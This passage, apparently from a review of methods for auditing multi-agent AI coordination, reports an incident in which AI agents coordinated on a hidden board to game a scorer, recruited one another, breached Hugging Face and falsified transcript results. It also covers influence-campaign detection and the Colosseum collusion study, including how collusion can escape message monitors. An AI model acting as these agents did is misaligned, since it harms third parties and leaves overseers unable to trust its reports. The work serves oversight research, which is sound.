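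OpenAI then searched more broadly for agents that had interacted with the main board between July 7 and July 13 and found 1,196 transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300 with the earlier set. A graph drawn from the earlier set alone would have missed most of the activity.

Wijk and colleagues sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact action that wrote the message. They traced six more to an agent but not to an action, usually because a transcript ended early or had lost a stretch when the agent's computer environment restarted, and could not identify the writer of the last one. They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. With a sample this small, 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 86% to 97%.

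This resembles the completeness test Wang and colleagues proposed, with the copy of the board as the fuller record. The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records, so comparing them revealed what one was missing.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, to connect writers with readers. For each section of an agent's transcript, the model picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. A read counted only if the agent did something with the message. The model also scored each read from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed its behaviour.

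These scores are an attempt at "did affect" arrows, but they have the same weakness as NeuroTaint's test for causes, since both depend on a language model's judgment. Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the agents with a message removed because they had no access to the research model that drove the incident, which OpenAI had deactivated. The list of matched messages also contained about 110,000 entries, well above the number of messages on the board, probably because it included many of the agents' failed attempts to post.

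The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, and filled in the rest by assuming a steady pace. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The test favoured stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger.

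The board's mailboxes show why tracing influence between agents requires knowing what each agent read as well as the order of events. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, treating the idea as new in its reasoning. A third mailbox appeared around eight hours after that. Within seven minutes, a fourth agent had inspected it, written that it would adopt the convention, and made its own. The transcripts clearly support only the last step, from the third mailbox to the fourth, although the dates alone suggest that the habit passed from agent to agent throughout. Wijk and colleagues believe that the second agent invented its mailbox independently.

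### How the agents divided the work

In the main board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part. Wijk and colleagues identified 24,778 messages between particular agents, about 39% of the messages that weren't files. This is probably an undercount, because their search required certain opening words and an explicit "to" or "from".

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, most of them to agents looking for ways to make cheating seem legitimate to the program that would score their work. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators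 became more active.

Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. The web version of Wijk and colleagues' report also includes a tree of assignments for 30 agents downstream of the coordinator.

The coordinator assigned some long-running agents as recruiters, to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances. In an early case without a recruiter, one agent urged another to try something that could crash it permanently. The second agent announced the experiment and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning others on the board not to repeat it.

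These experiments are good evidence that the group could do things none of its members could do alone. An agent stops running after it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the scorer handles the submission. On the board, agents that were about to finish arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others afterwards. One agent had the idea on July 9. The coordinator later read the early results and assigned three agents in turn to continue the work and recruit volunteers. On July 11, a volunteer with technical help from about six other agents obtained part of what they were looking for. A provenance graph can represent this chain from the first idea to the result.

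The evidence is weaker for the group's other achievements. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have matched several of these, but they note that further experiments would be needed to know how hard the achievements were. By July 13, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. They had worked out how to generate the flags but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to the investigators, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent could have passed more easily by just submitting its flag.

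The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same work. After an agent found a way in on July 11, the share of agents on the board taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 joined in all. They took separate parts of the attack, which they called lanes, and several agents mainly assigned the others to lanes.

The coordinator that was prominent on July 9 was not one of the attack's main organisers. The board's founder had prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, another agent found some, and a third gained much deeper access and began directing others. An auditor who watched only the agent that sent the most assignments would have been watching the wrong agent when the attack began.

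### What the arrows could not distinguish

The figures for assignments depend on message content, because an arrow from one agent to another may stand for an order, a question, a warning or thanks. The coordinator's 10% share comes from comparing two ways of deciding which messages were assignments, and Wijk and colleagues call it uncertain. Even with the surrounding text, their classifier could not reliably distinguish work on tricking the scorer from work on tampering with records, so they combined the two.

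A communication graph does not distinguish a veto from an approval. In one case, an agent that had access to an email account through a hacked system asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the plan. The graph would have contained the same two arrows if the reply had been "go ahead".

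Sometimes the agents treated silence as consent. In one group, one agent was responsible for a shared file that the others had agreed not to overwrite. The file disappeared and the responsible agent did not respond. A second agent announced a countdown, received no objection and restored the file from its own copy. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second. In its reasoning, the second agent had noted that the team wanted to wait but that there was a consensus to go ahead. It still waited for the countdown to pass without a veto before restoring the file. A communication graph shows only the messages agents send, so it would not show the role that silence played in this decision.

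Another time, an agent made a riskier proposal and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. In both cases, an agent announced a plan, heard no objection and acted. An auditor would need the timestamps and the text of the messages to see that the other agents had a fair chance to object in one case and almost none in the other.

Motive required the agents' written reasoning as well. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new recruits. Each agent could have several reasons:

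| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The message record shows hundreds of agents joining in after an alert about the breakthrough. Most of them seem to have read about an opportunity and decided that it suited their own aims. Orders or division of labour were among the reasons for only a quarter of this sample, though someone who saw only the sequence of messages might infer that the agents were following orders.

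The agents' reasoning did not fully settle why they carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and that stealing solutions was secondary. The AI analysts tried to assign each agent one main motive, and chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues' account is more specific, and it fits with many of the agents already being confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But they did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

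The tasks themselves were a common cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents therefore had the same problem, and the same reason to look for a way around it, before they made contact. A communication graph has no node for task difficulty, so an auditor would have to add the task list and earlier results to see this pattern.

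A chain of thought is text, not part of the model's internals, and an agent could in principle write it to mislead a reader. These agents wrote openly about cheating, and a search of the transcripts found no evidence that they had shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer. Their reasoning is therefore more credible as evidence of motive, though it may still leave out some of what influenced an action.

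### Missing links and false entries

The names on the board were weak evidence of identity because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys for digital signatures, and the board contained 429 signed messages. For nearly all the unsigned messages, investigators had to establish authorship from the transcripts. On the earlier boards, it would have been even harder to identify authors from the store's own records, because many agents shared a credential.

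Agents also used channels other than the main board. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the store. They say this fits what they saw, though they didn't investigate it carefully. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face's own datasets. The test with 100 messages cannot measure traffic on any of these other channels, because it starts from messages on the main board. The investigators searched the transcripts for other channels and concluded that these probably carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

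At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, misreport what happened because agents deliberately altered the results in them. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise, but their search missed several known cases and they could not rule out subtler ones. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say that the alterations appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may be referring to a different set of logs, but it does not explain the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues support their claim in more detail, including a count of the affected transcripts and examples of individual tests.

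The tamper-proof ledger that Tomašev and colleagues propose would not have solved this problem, because these entries were already false when they were recorded. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully editing an older transcript entry. To catch a result that was false from the start, an auditor needs a second record from a machine that the agent cannot control.

The copy of the board carries a similar risk, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the store and could have changed the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone had changed it much, since the deletion attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to change it. But they did not have the transcripts from July 19, when an agent would have had the best opportunity to do so.

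Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided the credits for this work, worth about $400,000, for free. These AI analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made the agents seem better coordinated or less deceptive than they were.

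GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific case of the analysts lying, but could not rule out that the analysts had misled them. The message counts come from fixed search patterns, so they depend less on the analysts' judgment than the accounts of motives and teamwork do. But analysts wrote most of the patterns, and the investigators did not check every one.

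### What could have revealed the board sooner

Unlike the briefing team, these agents had no approved reason to communicate. Any link between two of them was therefore a breach, even if they were helping each other solve a task in the intended way. Without interpreting any messages, an automatic check could have compared who wrote each entry in the store with who later read it, and raised an alarm at the first exchange between sandboxes. The check would have needed a separate identity for each agent and a way to ignore traces of ordinary package installations.

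OpenAI has chosen to rely more on monitoring chains of thought and actions. In hindsight, it estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert might not have been enough, since staff had already traced one to the board in June and let the run continue. To address that failure more directly, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. It is also writing rules for when to escalate signs of misbehaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

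## A simulated influence campaign on a social network

OpenAI's agents wrote to one another on a board, so investigators could read who had asked whom for what. People who look for covert campaigns on social media usually see only public activity, and the accounts in a campaign may never address one another. Researchers therefore developed a graph that doesn't require contact between accounts. A 2026 study applied it to AI agents in a controlled simulation, and the results are some of the best support for the strong claim.

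### Linking accounts by what they do

A co-action graph links two accounts that do the same unusual thing, such as sharing the same obscure post, using the same hashtags in the same order, or repeatedly posting within the same half-hour. The links have no direction and don't mean that either account affected the other, so the graph shows correlations rather than dependencies. It measures, for every pair of accounts, the kind of overlap that the writer and the checker had in the briefing example.

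*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes several earlier methods that linked accounts by shared web addresses or similar text. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), Pacheco, Hui and colleagues generalized this approach. The investigator chooses a type of action, records which accounts did what, and calculates how similar each pair of accounts is. The investigator then drops the weak links and examines the clusters that remain.

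Suppose the investigator looks at which posts 1,000 active accounts share. Popular posts should count for less, so a post that *n* accounts shared gets the weight log<sub>10</sub>(1000/*n*). Accounts A, B and C share three posts each. All three share a film star's announcement, as do 497 others, so its weight is 0.30. A and B also share a post from a tiny news site. Only ten accounts shared it, so its weight is 2. The remaining posts also have a weight of 2, but each was shared by only one of the three accounts.

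The usual measure is cosine similarity. For each post that both accounts shared, the investigator squares the weight, then adds up the squares. The total is divided by the "lengths" of the two accounts, where the length is the square root of the sum of squares over everything that account shared:

similarity(A, B) = (0.30² + 2²) / (2.84 × 2.84) = 0.51

similarity(A, C) = 0.30² / (2.84 × 2.84) = 0.01

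Pacheco and colleagues typically kept the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links. If 100,000 pairs of accounts have something in common, a 0.5% rule keeps 500 links. If the resulting cut-off is, say, 0.40, the rule keeps the link between A and B but drops the one between A and C. But it would keep 500 links even if nobody were coordinating. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) criticises such thresholds as arbitrary, because they force a yes-or-no answer about something that comes in degrees.

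### Fifty agents and three sets of instructions

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated a political influence campaign on a platform modelled on X. The main experiment had 50 agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. According to a preprint by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), ten agents ran the campaign and 40 played ordinary users, half sharing the campaign's politics and half opposing them. The ordinary agents had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election.

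Each run lasted 50 rounds. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half chosen at random from other accounts. It could then post, comment, re-share, follow someone or stay silent. The campaign agents had instructions to promote a candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start.

There were ten runs in each of three conditions:

- *Goal only*: the campaign agents knew the goal but not which other agents had it.
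- *Names*: each campaign agent also had a list of its teammates.
- *Names and meetings*: every five rounds, the campaign agents also met in a private channel, reviewed how their posts had done, and proposed three ideas each. A separate agent ranked the five most popular ideas and sent them back to the team.

| Measure | Goal only | Names | Names and meetings | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
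| Density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Clustering | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Similarity of posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Positive tone of comments | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Overlap in re-shares | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Density, clustering and reciprocity come from a graph of comments and re-shares within each group. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Clustering is how often two agents linked to the same third agent are also linked to each other. Reciprocity is the share of links that go both ways. The last row is the co-action measure, calculated the same way as the similarity of A and B above.

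The campaign agents also mostly re-shared one another's posts. Posts by other campaign agents made up 83% of their re-shares in the goal-only condition, 96% with names and 95% with meetings. Choosing among the other 49 agents at random would have given about 18%. Ordinary agents re-shared posts from better-organised campaigns more often. They re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times in the goal-only condition, 1.02 times with names and 1.19 times with meetings, though they commented about equally often in all three.

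### What the graph could and could not separate

The graph separated the campaign agents from the ordinary agents in every condition. The overlap in re-shares was 0.11 for ordinary agents and 0.35 for the most organised campaign. Two-thirds of that gap was already present when the campaign agents shared a goal but didn't know who their teammates were.

The graph was much worse at showing how the campaign was organised. An investigator would want to find hidden links such as private meetings, but density and reciprocity were slightly lower with meetings than without them. The overlap in re-shares rose from 0.30 without meetings to 0.35 with them. However, an investigator who saw only one campaign would have no second figure to compare, and so couldn't infer from the overlap that a private channel existed.

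Orlando and colleagues report that the differences in overlap between conditions are statistically significant. Their test probably overstates the certainty, because it treats each pair of agents as a separate observation although every campaign agent belongs to nine pairs. It is some reassurance that a larger simulation, with 100 campaign agents among 500, produced similar overlaps of 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40 in the three conditions. Density fell to between 0.03 and 0.05, because each agent had many more possible partners and acted in only about 4% of the rounds. A density threshold chosen from the small simulation would therefore have missed the larger campaign.

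The paper's main conclusion is that telling agents who shares their goal can produce nearly as much coordination as collective planning. The paper also states that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating. But the prompt in its appendix names each agent's teammates and includes an order to coordinate actively with them, adding that "Coordination is not optional". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the names from the effect of the order. Adding a condition with only the names would make that possible.

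The coordination in the last two conditions was not emergent, because the designers asked for it, but some of the tactics may have been. For example, one agent said it was re-sharing a post because several teammates had already engaged with it.

In the goal-only condition, the agents had no private contact and no list of names. They could still influence one another through public posts, and the campaign hashtag may have helped them recognize one another in the early rounds, when nobody else knew it. The identical instructions given to all ten agents were also a common cause of their behavior. A co-action graph does not represent instructions. A provenance graph that included each agent's prompt would show the common cause, but on a real platform only the campaign's operator would have the prompts.

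This makes it hard to distinguish a campaign from a group of unconnected supporters. Ten strangers who want the same candidate to win and the same hashtag to spread are in nearly the same position as the goal-only agents, and would probably produce a similar graph without breaking any rule. The baseline doesn't test this, because none of the ordinary agents were told to promote anything, and half of them opposed the candidate. A better control would be ten supporters whose prompts gave them the same goal but never mentioned a campaign.

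News could have a similar effect by sending many people to the same posts at once, but Orlando and colleagues did not test this. All 50 agents ran on the same model, so the model can't explain the gap between the two groups. However, copies of one model may behave alike without contact, which would raise the overlap in both groups.

A co-action graph may also miss division of labour, because it links agents that do the same thing. In one meeting, an agent proposed that each member highlight a different part of the message. The more closely a team followed that advice, the less its members' posts would have in common.

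### From a group average to a detector

Orlando and colleagues calculated averages for a group whose members they already knew. They did not test a detector, so the simulation gives no recall or false-alarm rate. An investigator would start with 50 unlabelled accounts, which can form over ten billion different groups of ten. A search for the most tightly connected ten would find some group even if there were no campaign.

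The simulated campaign was also unusually easy to see, since its agents made up 20% of the population and had no moderators to avoid. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge these differences from real platforms and say the results should be used to compare the conditions rather than to predict real-world impact. They also tested only one hashtag and relied on one model, after smaller models often failed to write suitable campaign posts.

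Agents trying to hide could reword their messages. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues matched sequences of hashtags partly because these might survive paraphrasing. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated version of Telegram for testing detectors, cites earlier work in which bot detectors trained on traditional data lost accuracy against a simulated network of accounts run by language models.

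### Innocent synchrony among real accounts

Better evidence on false alarms comes from Twitter, which published the posts of accounts it had suspended for taking part in state-backed campaigns. Researchers have compared these accounts with ordinary users who posted about the same topics at the same time.

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for campaigns from six countries. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one (0.5 is no better than guessing). With thresholds from earlier work, five co-action measures had average AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.61. Using the correct answers to choose the best thresholds raised the averages to between 0.52 and 0.72.

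Combining the five graphs and looking for accounts with many well-connected neighbours worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.83. However, the campaign accounts had far more data. The Chinese ones had about 2,700 posts each, compared with about 46 for each ordinary user, because the researchers collected at most 100 posts from each of the latter. Accounts with more posts have more chances to match one another, so some of the detector's success may come from how the data was collected.

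Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, got much weaker results on 26 campaigns. The combined graphs contained at least 60% of all possible links, so being well connected meant little. They instead made 1,000 random shuffles of which accounts had done what, without changing how many links each account and each item had, and kept only similarities that the shuffled data rarely matched. They scored each account by the largest number of measures that linked it to any one other account. The median AUROC was 0.56. The account score has only a few possible values, which may lower the AUROC, but it is still a poor basis for accusing anyone.

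Shuffling removes similarities that come from popular items or very active accounts, but not those that come from a shared interest, because fans of the same candidate share the same posts more often than chance would predict.

Small campaigns raise the same problem as rare collusion. One Russian campaign in this dataset has 20 accounts alongside 25,550 ordinary ones, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 256 ordinary accounts.

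A dispute about cooperation between governments shows how much the comparison group matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported deliberate interaction among the campaigns of thirteen states. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, checked this against ordinary users. For replies and re-shares, they scored how suspicious each account's contact with another state's campaign was:

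score = (*s* / *S*) × (*s* / *P*)

Here *s* is the number of times the account replied to (or re-shared) the campaign's posts, *S* is its total number of replies (or re-shares), and *P* is the number of posts the campaign made. An account that made 20 re-shares, 10 of them of posts from a campaign with 100 posts, scores 0.05. If it had made 1,000 re-shares in total, with the same 10 from the campaign, it would score 0.001.

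In the raw graph, the campaigns from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed to be connected to Qatar's. But the campaign accounts' scores were not significantly higher than those of ordinary users discussing the same topics (p = 0.49 for re-shares and 0.44 for replies). None of the 197 tests, which also covered shared links, hashtags and text, found significant coordination between states. The connections in the raw graph were therefore not good evidence of cooperation, although some states may still have cooperated, and comparison data existed for only some of the campaigns. Some of the connections may even have been hostile, since Luceri and colleagues note that the Egyptian and Emirati campaigns mainly targeted Iran and Qatar.

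Pacheco and colleagues give more everyday causes of false alarms. Unconnected readers post identical text when they use share buttons on news sites, and members of social movements openly agree to use the same hashtag. The largest cluster in their study of hashtags had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that sent tweets to President Trump about deaths from gun violence. The accounts were clearly coordinated, but the graph could not show whether the coordination was wrong. Pacheco and colleagues say that their method doesn't identify intent, authenticity or the mechanism behind the coordination.

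Some apparent false alarms may be correct, though. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) points out that Twitter may have missed some campaigns, and a detector that found them would seem less accurate than it was.

On social networks built for AI agents, how much coordination a study finds depends heavily on what it counts as a signal. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of a shared operator, such as duplicate posts or numbered names, in 13.7% of 27,270 agents on one such network, Moltbook. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classified 66.1% of 174,458 agents as "puppets", but most of these had posted several times in quick succession, which an automated agent can do alone. Its test for many agents posting in the same thread within five seconds, which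 is much closer to a co-action graph, flagged only 27 agents.

### Adding the shared tool to the graph

Pote and colleagues also tested whether it would help to know a possible common cause, the app that sent each post, which Twitter's data used to include. When they added shared use of apps to the other five measures, the median AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.64, and the score improved for all but one of the campaigns.

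The app records also showed that five apps connected with Russia's Internet Research Agency posted through just 12 accounts, and that activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours. Pote and colleagues conclude that one operator probably ran them. Two groups of the agency's accounts, with no members in common, spread the same false stories through different tools, perhaps because the operators had split the accounts up to avoid detection.

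But accounts can share an app without coordinating with each other. Russian and Venezuelan campaigns appeared in one cluster because both used the same commercial posting service, and Pote and colleagues treat them as unrelated. They also found a family of online games that acted through players' accounts without telling them. When they connected a test account to one of the games, the app followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts. A co-action graph could link the players to one another, but whoever ran the app would be doing the coordinating. Twitter, now X, has since removed the app field from its data, so outside investigators can no longer check new posts for shared apps.

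## Colosseum: when the same links carry honest or collusive messages

Researchers who studied Twitter had trouble identifying campaign accounts partly because ordinary users often produced the same graph patterns. A better detector may not solve this problem, because if honest and colluding groups produce similar graphs, probability theory limits how well any detector can distinguish them using the graph alone.

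### The limit on a graph-only detector

The limit is the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Let *C*(*g*) be the probability that a colluding group produces the graph *g*, and *H*(*g*) the probability that an honest group does. The distance is half the sum of the differences over all possible graphs:

TV = ½ Σ<sub>g</sub> |*C*(*g*) − *H*(*g*)|

It is 0 if both kinds of group produce every graph equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same graph.

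A detector that sees only the graph is in effect a list of graphs to flag. Its recall is the sum of *C*(*g*) over the list, and its false-alarm rate is the sum of *H*(*g*). The gap between them is largest when the list contains all the graphs that are more common among colluding groups and no others. That largest gap equals the total variation distance, so for every detector

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ TV.

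Suppose the graphs differ only in whether two agents have a private exchange, which happens in 80% of colluding groups and 60% of honest ones. The total variation distance is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.2 − 0.4|) = 0.2. An auditor who flags every group with a private exchange gets a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 60%, and no rule based only on the graph can make the gap between those rates larger than 0.2. Seeing a private exchange multiplies the odds of collusion by only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33.

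*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) states the same limit for a web service that sees incoming requests but not how the clients sending them coordinate. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent groups, the best possible accuracy is ½ × (1 + TV), which is 60% in this example. If the two distributions are identical, no detector can exceed 50%.

Auditors can raise the limit by collecting more information. If a plan to break the rules appears in the messages of 50% of colluding groups and 5% of honest ones, reading the messages gives a gap of at least 0.45. Watching the same group for longer may also help. Over ten jobs, the largest possible gap in the private-exchange example rises from 0.2 to 0.51 if the jobs are independent. But if 60% of honest groups and 80% of colluding groups talk privately on every job out of habit, watching ten jobs is no more informative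 than watching one.

### A shared room and a false claim

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set up teams in which honest and colluding pairs can have the same links. Each team solves a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Every agent controls some of the choices and knows only some of the scoring rules, so the agents exchange messages before they choose. The objective is to maximise the sum of all the scores:

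*F*(*x*) = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + *f*<sub>K</sub>(*x*)

Here *x* is the full set of choices, and each *f* scores the choices that one rule concerns.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each have an agent that must book the same meeting room for an hour. The room is free at 9:00, 10:00, 2:00 and 3:00. Ann's booking is worth 5 points at 9:00 and Bob's is worth 5 at 2:00. Carol's is worth 5 at 10:00 but only 2 at 3:00. Double bookings lose points. The best plan gives everyone their favourite hour and scores 15.

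Ann's and Bob's agents want to keep 10:00 free in case Ann's meeting overruns. They privately agree to tell Carol's agent that the room is closed then. Carol's agent believes them and books 3:00, so the team scores 12.

The team's regret is the best possible score minus the actual score, which is 3 here. Each agent also has its own regret, which is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. Individual regret is 0 for Ann's and Bob's agents and 3 for Carol's, because 10:00 was still free. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it, or 3 − 0 = 3.

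These figures measure how well each agent chose, but not why it chose as it did. The same private exchange between Ann's and Bob's agents could belong to any of these cases:

| What happened | Private link in the graph | Visible plan in the text | Team's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agreed who would take which hour | Yes | No | 0 |
| They planned the lie and it worked | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| They planned the lie, but Carol's agent checked the calendar | Yes | Yes | 0 |
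| The lie worked, but their plan looked innocent | Yes | No | 3 |
| They were honest, but Carol's agent misread the calendar | Yes | No | 3 |

A well-disguised plan and an honest mistake give the same three results. To tell them apart, an auditor could check where Carol's agent got its information, or run the task many times with and without the private channel.

Nakamura and colleagues use this kind of comparison. They define collusion by how far the coalition's choices reduce the score. In practice, they compare the result with a run without collusion, since a real team may fall short of the optimum anyway. This comparison makes regret better evidence of collusion, but it requires knowing what the team was supposed to maximise. The briefing team has no scoring formula, so its operator would first have to decide how many points to deduct for a skipped source.

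### The same channel with different instructions

The experiments use three tasks. In one, based on the ticketing software Jira, each agent claims a software ticket or skips. The team scores more for completed and urgent tickets, and loses points for duplicate claims and for claims by agents that lack the skills or time. The other two tasks are scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. Agents take turns writing messages for several rounds and then choose their actions.

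The main test covered nineteen models under three conditions. In the control condition, the agents had only a public channel. In the second, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, but the instructions didn't mention collusion. In the third, the pair had a private channel and were told to maximise their own joint reward as a secret coalition. A language model, GPT-5.4, scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

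| Compared with the control | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

A graph of who can talk to whom would be identical with and without the instructions to collude, so the total variation distance between the two cases would be 0. A graph of the messages sent might differ a little, for example if colluders used the channel more. But agents wrote in turn, so the pattern could not vary much. The judge did much better by reading the text, although these counts are of models and do not give its recall on individual runs.

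Colosseum also makes the stronger claim that most models are prone to collude as soon as they have a private channel, but the evidence for this is weak. If the channel had no effect on actions, at least 11 of 19 models would still show a higher coalition advantage about a third of the time. Averaged over all 19 models, the advantage rose by 0.31 points (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), while the judge's score rose by 0.51 points (interval 0.35 to 0.71). The private channel therefore clearly changed what the agents wrote, but there is no good evidence that it changed what they did across models in general.

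Even the change in the messages may not be collusion. In one example from the channel-only condition, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplicates. This is ordinary teamwork that would look unremarkable in public. One of the judge's three scoring guides counts secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so the private channel could have raised the score by itself. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. A useful control would give the pair a second channel that everybody can read.

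The judge is also imperfect. Three people scored 36 of the transcripts without knowing which condition each came from. The judge's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on whether agents had tried to tamper with others' decisions (0.37) or to manipulate them (0.42). Scores also fell when a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, was the judge.

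### Plans that fail and gains without a visible plan

Agents sometimes plan to collude but then choose actions that don't help them. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper" and found it with Kimi K2, an open-weight model. To check whether the order of play explained the result, the researchers let the colluders choose first. The colluders still gained no significant advantage, although better actions were available.

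A monitor would flag these agents if it read their messages but miss them if it checked only the results. An operator would probably want the warning, because the same agents might succeed with an easier task or a better underlying model. But an auditor who estimated the harm from the transcript would overestimate it. A provenance graph could help by showing whether the agents acted on their private plan.

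More elaborate instructions did not necessarily make collusion more effective. In a test with six Kimi K2 agents, two of them colluding, simply telling the pair to maximise their joint reward raised their advantage more than urging them to deceive and manipulate. The coalition with the most alarming transcript may therefore be less successful than others.

The paper also describes hidden collusion, in which the actions favour the coalition but the judge sees little wrong with the messages. According to the main text, a private channel without instructions mostly produces this kind, because 11 models had a higher advantage and only two had a clearly higher judge score. According to the appendix, nearly the opposite is true, and the effect is mainly on communication. The appendix's statistical tests are more convincing than the main text's counts, so hidden collusion remains a possibility rather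 than a general finding.

The best evidence for it comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers ran on 50 versions of the task. The private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 points but the judge's score by only 0.13. However, they chose this model because it had shown a large effect in the first ten versions, and the 50 appear to include those ten. The confidence interval for the advantage runs from 0.07 to 4.30, so the true effect could be tiny. If the true effect is as large as the measured one, relative to the variation between runs, an auditor would need about 75 pairs of runs, with the channel open in one and closed in the other, for an 80% chance of detecting it, and few operators will repeat a real job that many times.

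A text monitor can easily miss hidden collusion because messages can carry a meaning that an outside reader does not see. Detection also depends on writing style. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages, and the judge's score did not rise above the control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote longer messages and scored higher than in the control. Nakamura and colleagues don't know which features of the writing allow agents to coordinate efficiently without being flagged by the judge.

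### Harm that the total score hides

An outcome monitor also needs to measure more than the team's total score. In the hospital task, one agent controls the shared supplies and the others run departments. Some coalitions had instructions to help themselves without reducing the overall score. When such a coalition included the supply agent, the team's regret, where 0 is best, stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as for honest teams. The coalition's own regret was only 0.02 to 0.08, and the coalition usually did better than the other agents.

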